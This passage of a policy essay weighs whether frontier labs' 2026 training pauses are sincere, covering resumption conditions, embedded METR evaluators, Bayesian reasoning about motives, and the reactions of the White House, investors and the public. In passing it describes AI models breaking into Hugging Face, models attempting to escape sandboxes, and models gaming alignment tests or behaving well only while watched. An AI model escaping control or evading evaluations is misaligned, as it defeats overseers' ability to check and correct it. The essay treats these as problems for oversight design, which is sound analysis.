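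Critics could fairly ask why Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait if it thinks 60 to 90 days is right. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to commercial pressure. A sincere lab would accept a longer wait under a law that also bound its rivals than it would alone, so the gap isn't evidence of hypocrisy. But so far Anthropic has shown only that it will accept a fraction of the wait it recommends.

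The penalties in Anthropic's June plan would also make a poor moat. A fine of 1% of revenue would be $500 million for a lab with $50 billion in revenue and $2 million for a lab with $200 million. Both would lose the same share of revenue, whereas a fixed compliance cost would take a larger share from the smaller lab. Someone trying to eliminate small competitors with fines would prefer a flat amount.

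Anthropic's support for tighter controls on chip exports to China, however, fits the suspicion of a moat, since the controls would hold back competitors and do Anthropic little harm. The November programme therefore contains some measures that would help Anthropic and others that would probably hurt it. A legislator can separate the two kinds without first deciding whether Amodei is sincere.

A selfish wish to avoid harsher regulation fits the whole programme better than a moat does. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others, and mentions Senator Bernie Sanders' push to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. A company that feared a ban might volunteer for a 90-day wait. This would explain why Amodei supports rules that would cost Anthropic money but rejects a general pause. Such a motive would give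 legislators a reason to ask for more than the labs had offered, though the rules would be just as useful.

### Asking at once, later or through other people

Anthropic asked for legislation in the same essay that announced its delay. This had a practical advantage, because a company that has just tried a measure can tell legislators how it worked. It also made it likely that people would discuss the two together. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) summarised the labs' appeals two days later and added that perhaps they just wanted to "cement their market position and block new competitors". The comment didn't mention the delay.

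Anthropic would not have looked disinterested if it had announced the delay in November and saved the legislation for the spring. Critics would have had only the delay to explain for a few months, but the company had lobbied for years and its June proposal was already public. Since October, Sacks had been attacking a bill he attributed to the company, so few people in Washington would have been unsure what it wanted. Waiting would also have lost valuable time if AI is advancing as fast as Amodei believes.

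Leaving the request to others looks more promising, especially as Curi found that Washington was tired of hearing from AI executives. The July letter was a partial attempt at this. It came from employees, but Amodei signed it and Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it, so it was never very independent of the companies. People who agree with a lab are easily suspected too. Sacks has questioned METR's independence and suggested that Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was staged.

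Trahan's bill is a better example of the indirect route. According to the Institute for Law & AI, she wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities motivated her to support it. After Anthropic had published evidence of a danger and held back a model, Trahan negotiated the bill with a colleague who wanted preemption. The bill differs from what Anthropic later asked for, so it is harder to dismiss as the company's own design. The drawback of this route for a sincere lab is that other people may write a bad law.

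A lab can also pause and ask for binding rules while keeping the two separate, by setting conditions for restarting that don't depend on legislation and keeping to them whether or not a bill passes. Anthropic has partly done this, since Amodei tied the January restart to progress on safety and security and did not mention any vote in Congress. If a bill failed during a long pause, whether the lab restarted would be an unusually good test of its motive.

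## Published conditions for resuming, and outside checks

If a lab alone decides when its pause ends, it can restart as soon as the pause becomes expensive. Suppose a lab promises not to train its next model until it has fixed a safety problem, and the fix will take 20 weeks. The pause costs the lab $50 million a week for the first six weeks. Then a competitor releases a better model, and the cost rises to $500 million a week. Keeping the promise would cost $7.3 billion in total, but the lab could limit the cost to $300 million by declaring the problem solved after six weeks.

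On the first day, nobody outside the lab can tell which of these it will do, and its managers may not know either. While the lab is losing $500 million a week, they will find it easier to believe that a half-finished fix is good enough, so the pause could end too early even if nobody lies.

### What a usable condition contains

Resumption criteria are conditions that a lab states in advance and has to meet before it restarts paused work. Outsiders can use them only if they include a test somebody else could run, a passing score, a named judge, and a consequence for restarting early.

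Anthropic's condition for ending its November delay is much looser. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The table compares this condition with an invented one that has all four parts.

| | Anthropic's condition | A precise condition |
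|---|---|---|
| Test | "Safety and security progress" | Outside experts spend four weeks trying to steal the weights of an existing model, and a small model trained with the new methods attempts 3,000 tasks in which it could try to escape |
| Passing score | Anthropic is "satisfied" | The experts fail, and the model never tries to escape |
| Judge | Anthropic | A named outside evaluator, which publishes the results |
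| Early restart | Criticism | The evaluator announces it within two days, and the lab forfeits a $500 million deposit |

The number of tasks matters. If a model tries to escape in one task out of every 1,000, the chance that it completes 3,000 tasks without trying is:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

A clean result would therefore be good evidence that the true rate is lower than one in 1,000. With only 300 tasks, a model with that rate would have a clean record 74% of the time. A lab that could retake the 3,000-task test with such a model would have a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts, even if it never improved the model. The evaluator should therefore publish every attempt.

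A lab could also train its model to pass the evaluator's tests. Mint Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot scheme that makes this harder. Google cannot see the test prompts in the scheme, according to three Google DeepMind researchers.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks much of the talk about verification is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether its training just taught it to game the benchmark. If she is right, a lab could meet a precise condition for resuming and still have a dangerous model.

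This is a serious problem for the 3,000 tasks, since a model that recognised the test might behave well only until it was over. It matters less for the attempted theft, because stealing weights is a fairly well-understood crime. A lab could reasonably set a numerical condition for security and, for alignment, name an outside judge who must publish the reasons for a decision. That would still be much better than resuming when the lab feels satisfied.

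Anthropic has written more precise goals than the one for January. In February 2026, it aimed to build its own system for finding jailbreaks, inputs that get a model past its safeguards, by the start of 2027. For the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, the system had to match the combined findings of all participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it met the goal on October 6, almost three months early.

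Anthropic used bounties on its biological weapons safeguards for the comparison, although the goal had also mentioned chemical weapons. There may be a good reason for the omission, but readers can ask about it only because the goal was specific. Anthropic still judged for itself whether it had met the goal, and it would have faced little more than embarrassment if it had missed.

### What the labs said about restarting

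Some of OpenAI's August conditions were easier to check than others. An outsider with access could confirm that engineers had moved the paused Astra jobs to more secure systems. But for its largest reinforcement learning run, OpenAI required more evidence from smaller runs without specifying how much, so it could end the wait at any time.

OpenAI also introduced a precise rule for starting a pause. Nolan reports that the company's new monitoring tools alert safety and security staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by a model, and automatically pause the work if staff can't resolve the alert in that time. Because the pause is automatic, it doesn't depend on an executive's willingness to lose money that day. But OpenAI's own staff decide what counts as resolving an alert, so they also decide when the work continues.

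Anthropic's condition for resuming in the summer was mostly technical. Mills and Sabin report that the company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the enclosed systems in which it tests models. Such conditions are harder to fudge than a general feeling of safety because someone can check whether a monitoring tool is running, although a running tool can still miss most escape attempts.

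In both cases, most of the outside scrutiny came after the restart. OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning was over by August 18, and METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in on August 26. Anthropic had restarted most of its reinforcement learning by August 31, when it was still "planning to work with METR for an independent review" of its own incidents. Neither lab made an outsider's findings a condition for restarting that work. After its September pause, OpenAI again restarted before METR and Redwood Research had verified its security fixes.

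Steven Adler, a co-founder of the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". One lab could make its own pacing predictable by publishing its conditions for resuming before it needs them, and verifiable by letting outsiders check whether it has met them. It can't extend that pacing across the frontier, because it doesn't control what other labs do. A critic who demands all three from a single lab is asking for something close to a law, and so couldn't consistently fault the lab for lobbying for one.

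### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic once had something close to a published condition for pausing and resuming. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, it sorted models into safety levels by how dangerous they could be. It promised to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards, and it could resume once it had built the safeguards for the next level. The company judged its own compliance, but others could hold it to its promise.

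Anthropic weakened the promise in stages. The second version of the policy, in October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer reached the same level of danger without equivalent protections. The third version, in February 2026, dropped the promise to stop even if others continued. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic would now consider a delay if it was ahead of its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised regular public risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, which includes the jailbreak target.

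Kaplan's argument, which Amodei also makes against slowing down alone, may well be right, and Anthropic announced the change openly. But the original promise was valuable because it would have applied in a close race, when stopping does a company the most harm, and Anthropic withdrew it because the race had become close. As far as outsiders know, the company never had to stop a training run under the old policy, so they never saw the promise tested. Readers now have good reason to think Anthropic might revise any condition it sets for itself when keeping it would hurt the company too much.

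The change helps Anthropic in a less obvious way. If the old promise had forced the company to delay its next model, the delay would have shown only that it keeps its promises. Amodei instead presented the November delay as voluntary, which makes it slightly better evidence that Anthropic's leaders wanted to slow down. But it is worse evidence of what they would do next time, when a pause might cost ten times as much.

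A replacement promise would be more believable if Anthropic could not quietly change it. For example, the company could commit to giving six months' notice before weakening any condition for resuming, and to applying the old condition to any pause already under way. It could then still correct a bad policy, but could not weaken a condition to get out of a current pause.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

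An outside judge needs to see much of what the lab sees. The embedded evaluators that Amodei promised in September would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training and the finished models. He called admitting them the key step in making promises about pace verifiable, and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

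On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six evaluators have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and it has held early talks with Hugging Face.

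The embedded team's terms are better than METR's earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under those earlier terms. They saw only the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it didn't and removed nothing. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company has no such veto over the embedded team.

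Anthropic can still require METR to remove sensitive details, and it did so heavily in METR's November assessment of its research speed. METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which is an improvement on a report with undisclosed omissions.

Some redactions are hard to avoid. Anthropic doesn't want to publish details that could help attackers or competitors, and an evaluator who holds a lab's secrets is also a target for thieves. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. But a lab can report that a pause has begun or ended without revealing trade secrets. It could waive in advance its right to redact a few facts, such as the dates of a halt, whether a covered run had started, and whether the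 lab had met its published conditions.

The White House accord of September 29 is weaker. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Anthropic's October update, the signatories pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Amodei later wrote that the accord "advocated similar steps across the industry". That is true but generous, because a company could keep the pledge by hiring an auditor for a few weeks a year. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed at the White House that the public needed to be confident the technology works as intended. It also reports that the administration was considering giving the accord legal force.

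Mint Research reports that an Illinois law, SB 315, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, starting January 1, 2028. Because the law is binding, a lab can't drop the audits when they become inconvenient. But compliance auditors can only compare a lab's conduct with the rules that apply to it, so their audits would reveal little about a pause that no rule required.

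### Whether METR is independent enough

Many people doubt that the available evaluators are independent. Olson writes that safety research organisations often employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff, take money from funders concerned with existential risk, and accept free use of the labs' models. Sceptics in the industry told him that METR's financial and personal ties to Anthropic would make it unacceptable to rival labs.

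*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes the fullest case against METR and concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

METR's funding also links it indirectly to Anthropic. METR received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the money to reach METR, but admits this is impossible to prove.

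Two of Gyges's other objections would apply even if METR had no ties to Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees to check a company with thousands, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. A bank can't do that to its supervisors, so Amodei's comparison with banking is a poor one.

METR says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies, cannot take donations made by or at the direction of frontier lab employees, and discloses any conflict of interest that it can't remove. It acknowledges using "significant free tokens". These rules deal with direct payments quite well, but they don't cover money that comes from a lab's investors through other organisations, and they can do little about friendships.

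METR's conduct is better evidence of its independence than its rules are. Three weeks after Anthropic announced the embedded team, METR published its disagreement with the company about the early warning threshold. An evaluator that wanted only to please the company would probably have kept quiet. METR has also been modest about its role. In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

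METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it relies on strong working relationships with companies and that this affected the design of the exercise. For example, it offered participants a "silent exit option". That may have been a sensible way to persuade labs to join a pilot, but it would be a bad way to verify a pause, because a lab that wanted to restart early could end the arrangement without anyone hearing about it. An evaluator monitoring a pause should be free to announce that it has lost access. It could also publish a short monthly statement that the work is still stopped, so that a missing statement would alert people.

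The objection to METR's ties is much stronger if METR decides when work can restart than if it only confirms that work has stopped. Deciding that a model is now safe enough to continue means weighing ambiguous evidence, and an evaluator who is friends with the staff could lean towards the company without noticing. A friendly evaluator would have to lie to report that a run was still paused when it wasn't. Half a dozen people can also check whether a run is paused, because a large training run occupies tens of thousands of chips and leaves records.

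Cotra proposes publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust that evaluators weren't lying outright, but they could judge the difficult questions for themselves and more easily see which evaluators were too friendly. She points to METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, which explained its methods but left out the prompts and code. Her proposal works well when the evidence is public, but it helps much less when the lab has redacted most of what the evaluator found informative.

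A lab could also choose evaluators whom its critics would trust. Olson reports that some people with Washington ties were considering setting up evaluation organisations. They might know less about AI than METR's staff, and EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If a test is repeatable, METR could run it first and a team recommended by Sacks or Gurley could run it again.

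Anthropic's other evaluators need the same scrutiny as METR. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture formed a business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to help large companies adopt Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 of its own staff to use it. That conflict of interest seems larger and more ordinary than METR's.

The judge could be a government body instead. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested new legislation could let a federal centre for AI standards decide when a pause is warranted. A lab could not remove that judge, but Congress would have to act first.

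### What outside checks can prove

People who think a lab paused for attention would expect it to restart once the publicity fades. A good answer to them would be for the lab to publish its condition for resuming and put up a large deposit, which it would lose if it restarted before an outside judge found the condition met. An independent evaluator could also confirm that the danger was real, but that might help the lab's marketing, because people are more likely to believe an evaluator than the lab when told that a model is frighteningly capable.

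Embedded evaluators are most useful for addressing the suspicion that a pause is cover for a delay that would have happened anyway. METR's team had begun work at Anthropic by mid-October, before the November date on which the company says it would have started pre-training its next model. Anthropic could let METR report whether that date was firm and whether the chips and data were ready. This would largely settle the suspicion without revealing anything about the model. A restart condition alone would not, because a lab with a failed run could set itself a demanding safety test and repair the run while it waited.

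Published conditions and outside checks do little to rebut the charge that a lab paused to gain a regulatory moat. Evaluators can confirm that the lab stopped, that the danger existed and that the lab met its conditions before it restarted, but all of this could be true of a lab that also hoped for a law that would hold back its rivals. Employee-like access might let evaluators read messages in which executives discussed the law. Evidence that the executives wanted it would not prove that they paused to get it, since a sincere lab would probably want it too. If evaluators found no such messages, the executives might still have discussed the law in person.

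## Which audiences dismiss a pause

An outside judge could publish everything it knew about a pause, and two readers might still disagree about the lab's motives because they began with different opinions of the lab. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how far apart they could reasonably remain. Suppose a sincere lab would pause with probability 0.5 and a cynical lab with probability 0.1. If a listener's belief that the lab is sincere starts at p, then after a pause it should be:

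0.5p ÷ [0.5p + 0.1 × (1 − p)]

A listener who starts out 20% confident that the lab is sincere ends at 56%. One who starts at 2% ends at 9% and still thinks the lab is very probably faking, even though both weighed the evidence the same way.

The answer also depends on how often the listener thinks a cynical lab would pause.

| Belief in sincerity before the pause | Cynical lab pauses with probability 0.1 | With probability 0.4 | With probability 0.5 |
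|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9% | 2.5% | 2% |
| 20% | 56% | 24% | 20% |
| 90% | 98% | 92% | 90% |

A lab can make its pause harder to fake, but it can do little about people's existing opinion of the lab. More pauses would help in principle. If each were equally informative, the listener who starts at 2% would reach 34% after the second and 72% after the third. But several pauses by one lab in one year would be less persuasive than that, since a lab that faked one for publicity would probably fake the next for the same reason.

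### The White House

Most of the reactions to the labs in 2026 were to calls for a slowdown, especially in Washington. *五个男人的一台“AI末日”戏* (Haoran 浩然, 2026), a commentary published on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes a phone call that President Trump made on September 14 to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Huang put the call on speaker, and the audience heard Trump call the recent talk of AI escaping control a hoax and say that China would be happiest if America slowed down. Huang agreed, to applause.

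Trump's two objections, that the labs are faking their fear and that a pause would help China, don't fit together very well. If the labs were only pretending to be afraid, they would presumably only pretend to stop, and China would gain nothing. Proof that a lab had really stopped would therefore weaken the hoax charge but make the worry about China more serious, so Trump could come to believe a pause was real and dislike it even more.

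The title of TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* (2026) indicates that Vice President JD Vance was also responding to a request for rules. Someone who suspected a regulatory moat could have used that phrase, but so could someone struck by how worried the companies were. TechRadar itself complained that none of the leaders calling for restraint had said which forthcoming model would arrive later as a result. Naming a delayed model was a fair test in September, and Anthropic partly met it in November by delaying pre-training of its next model, though it did not name a release date that had slipped.

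The administration has not always opposed checks on the labs. Haoran reports that in May Trump was about to sign an order requiring a 90-day government safety review of frontier models. On the day of the signing, Sacks called to warn that the order would slow American AI. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also objected, and Trump cancelled the signing. Trump's position seems to depend heavily on who talks to him, so a pause might matter less to him than what his advisers say about it. Musk's objection also makes his endorsement of a slowdown four months later look less wholehearted, although OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in between, which could have changed his mind.

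### Investors

Investors' reaction to an actual pause is easy to measure but hard to interpret. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day it announced its delay, mostly for other reasons. Even a rise caused by the delay would not show whether investors believed in it. The delay gave investors a reason to sell only if they believed in it and expected it to hurt the business, not if they thought it was for show or too short to matter.

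Markets fell after the September call, which suggests that investors feared an industry-wide slowdown more than a delay at one company. The drop doesn't necessarily reflect an opinion about whether the call was sincere, since a shared slowdown would affect far more companies.

Olson compares Anthropic's position before its listing to Oppenheimer meeting stock analysts. Mowshowitz (2026) remarked in *AI #192* that the company's messaging to investors differed from its other rhetoric. This difference can help in judging a pause. If a lab tells the public that a delay is a serious sacrifice but tells shareholders that it will hardly matter, one of those audiences has reason to doubt what it was told.

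### Nvidia and the open-model companies

Huang and Zuckerberg rejected the September call, but their reasons would not apply to a pause by one lab. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Huang as saying "we don't need any new laws". He thought each company should pace itself until it was confident the market would appreciate what it released. Zuckerberg wrote that every lab has the responsibility and incentive to move at a safe pace, and "the ability to take its own actions" to do so.

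A lab that stopped alone would be doing roughly what Zuckerberg recommends. He could accept that the lab was sincere and still oppose a law. Huang has more to lose, because Nvidia would sell fewer chips if pauses spread. He has also argued that alarming predictions about AI, such as the imminent replacement of radiologists, have not come true on schedule. A pause can't rebut that argument because it doesn't show that the forecasts are right.

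Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was friendlier. He welcomed "deliberate pacing" and liked the idea of embedded evaluators, but wrote that the effort "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities". Many businesses have a more practical worry, which is that the open-weight models they use could be restricted. Olson reports that an attempt to control AI could lead to such restrictions, that Chinese start-ups make most of the best open-weight models, and that some American companies use these models to save money and to protect themselves from possible competition from the frontier labs. These businesses would lose almost nothing from a pause unless a law followed it.

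### Gavin Baker's objection

Baker, the technology investor, is harder to win over than any of these executives, because proof of sincerity, which the labs find so difficult to provide, would not be enough. He accepted that Amodei was sincere in September but opposed the proposals anyway, writing, "I do not want a few humans in control of intelligence."

If Baker is already almost certain that Amodei is sincere, a pause can't make him much more certain. He might still oppose the plan for other reasons. Suppose he thinks it would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points but raise the chance of a few companies permanently controlling AI by 5 points, and he considers the two outcomes equally bad. He would oppose the plan however much he trusted Amodei. To change his mind, somebody would have to show him that the danger was greater than he thought, or change the plan so that it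 concentrated less power. A public regulator the labs didn't choose might help, as might a law that expired unless Congress renewed it.

Sincerity could even make Baker's worry worse, because a chief executive who believes he is protecting humanity may refuse to give up control for any amount of money, whereas one who wants only money may accept a high enough offer.

However, Baker was objecting to proposed rules. If the leading lab stopped alone for six months, its competitors would catch up and control of AI would spread more widely. Baker could consistently welcome that outcome while opposing a joint slowdown that left the same few companies in front. Someone who cared mainly about safety might well have the opposite preferences.

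A decent reply to Baker is that a few people already control the most capable models. Leaving the labs alone would not change that, and embedded evaluators would at least let some outsiders see what the labs were doing. His objection holds only if the plan would concentrate power more than the present race does. That is possible, particularly if the rules kept out newcomers, but he would have to argue for it.

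In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026) also accepts that Amodei is sincere, and proposes a law that would partly address Baker's concern by requiring any company that offers a model to the public to publish its weights. Gold, who builds AI infrastructure, says this would slow the labs down and require "real sacrifice" from Anthropic. The sacrifice would be real because customers could run Claude without paying Anthropic.

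But refusing Gold's request is poor evidence of cynicism, because a lab could have honest reasons to refuse. Nobody can recall published weights if the model turns out to be dangerous. The proposal also exempts models that a lab keeps for internal use, so a lab might respond by keeping its best models to itself. That would leave a few people in control of the most powerful AI and do nothing about accidents during internal use.

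### Safety researchers

Safety researchers have reacted to the pauses themselves more than any other group, and few of them think the labs are pretending. For example, when Coxon quit Anthropic, he said that the people building the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*).

A researcher who is already 90% confident in a lab's good intentions becomes 98% confident after a pause that would be hard to fake, and the extra 8 points change very little. Häggström, Lifland and Adler wanted longer halts or ones that outsiders could verify. More evidence of good intentions would not satisfy people who think the measures are too weak.

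For people like Coxon, the labs' conduct is worse if their warnings are sincere. A company that exaggerates the danger to sell software is dishonest but may not be putting anyone's life at risk, whereas one that believes its product could kill everyone and resumes work after a two-week pause is knowingly taking that risk.

### What pollsters have asked the public

Public First, a London polling company, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for *Politico* on September 13–15, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about half said AI leaders who warn that the technology could ultimately kill humanity genuinely believe it. Another 26% said the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important.

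By this measure, a minority of people see the warnings as hype. The poll may understate cynicism, because someone who suspects the labs want favourable laws would not necessarily call their warnings marketing. The timing could also have affected the answers, since the interviews began the day after Amodei's essay and within days of Coxon's resignation.

People can also believe that AI leaders are sincere without trusting them. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 24% of Americans had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 74% had little or none. Even if everyone who trusts these leaders also thinks they believe their warnings, about a quarter of Americans still think the leaders are sincere but don't trust them. This estimate is rough because it compares two surveys two weeks apart, but many Americans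 evidently share Baker's view.

Americans view slowing AI much more favorably than they view the people who run it. In the same Quinnipiac survey, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast, while 8% think development is too slow.

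Support for stopping depends on how pollsters ask. In the *Politico* poll, 48% said AI was good enough and companies should pause development, while 31% wanted them to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted slower development but not a stop.

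The popularity of a slowdown makes a pause slightly weaker evidence that a lab is sincere. A cynical lab has more to gain from pausing when most of the public wants it to, so listeners should expect cynical labs to pause more often.

Views of AI risk also differ by party. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how conservative and liberal focus groups responded to arguments for AI safeguards. In July, the researchers cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August, they replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in, and the argument became much more persuasive.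 Most participants had never heard of the break-in, and many were horrified.

Engagious changed other parts of the script between the rounds, and focus groups are too small to measure opinion precisely. But the result makes sense, since a listener can believe the story of a break-in without trusting a chief executive. A lab that wants the public to accept a pause should probably explain what its model did before it says how worried its leaders are. This would help show that the danger is real, though it would not reveal much about why the lab stopped.

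None of these surveys asked about a lab that had stopped work. The closest evidence is in Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL*, which collected voters' opinions in their own words. One Ohio Democrat said that Anthropic's refusal to give in to White House demands had made her more positive about it than about any other AI company. She is only one person, and she liked the defiance as much as any principle behind it, but a lab's action did change her mind.

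### Views that no pause could disturb

Some critics make claims that a pause could not refute. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that extinction warnings can double as a sales pitch for the technology's power. Even a sincere warning can do this, so proof of sincerity would not count against the argument. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the threat of extinction a story imposed by the AI industry. On that view, a lab that halted its work would be acting on its own story. Better evidence against Ball would be that people with no stake in the industry came to fear extinction independently, as some did long before there was much of an industry.

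Other sceptics change their minds. Horváth (2026), writing for the Hungarian news site 444, said that technology executives had habitually used talk of danger to keep up the hype. But he considered it a turning point when nearly all the most important executives agreed on a temporary slowdown, even though they had given up very little by agreeing.

The hardest view to test is that everyone's position on AI serves their own interests. Haoran comes close to it. In his account, Amodei calls for a slowdown to raise Anthropic's valuation before it goes public, Altman cites safety to excuse OpenAI's decision not to go public, and Musk wants his rivals held back. He says Huang opposes a slowdown because he wants to sell chips, and Trump opposes it partly because of the midterm elections. Haoran complains that predictions of an AI catastrophe are unfalsifiable, but his own theory has much the same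 problem because it explains both going public and staying private.

Haoran's case is better than that summary suggests, because he gives reasons for the differences. OpenAI was losing money and growing more slowly, while Anthropic had become profitable. If he is right, OpenAI will list once its finances improve, whether or not it has solved its safety problems. He also treats it as evidence of bad faith that the labs weakened their safety promises, and that xAI was starting reinforcement learning on a new model while Musk endorsed the slowdown. But these facts are evidence of bad faith only if keeping the promises and stopping the training would have been evidence of good faith. So by Haoran's own reasoning, a real halt should be some evidence of good faith.

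A critic who takes a pause as further evidence that a lab is cynical must also take continued training as evidence that it is sincere. Suppose the critic starts with a 20% belief that the lab is sincere, and thinks a cynical lab would pause with probability 0.8 and a sincere one with probability 0.5. A pause then lowers that belief to 14%, but continued training should raise it to 38%, because on these assumptions a sincere lab is more likely to carry on. Few critics would accept this. Most treat continued training as proof of greed, and they can't consistently count both choices against the lab.

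Before Anthropic's January decision, critics can state how likely they think the company would be to restart on schedule if it were cynical and if it were sincere. One might give a probability of 0.95 for a cynical company and 0.6 for a sincere one, since a sincere company might also finish its safety work on time. If Anthropic then restarted on schedule, a critic who had thought it 20% likely to be sincere would lower that estimate to 14%. If it extended the delay, the same critic would raise the estimate to 67%, and one who began at 2% would raise it to 14%. A critic who gives both kinds of company the same probability of restarting can't later cite the restart as evidence of cynicism.
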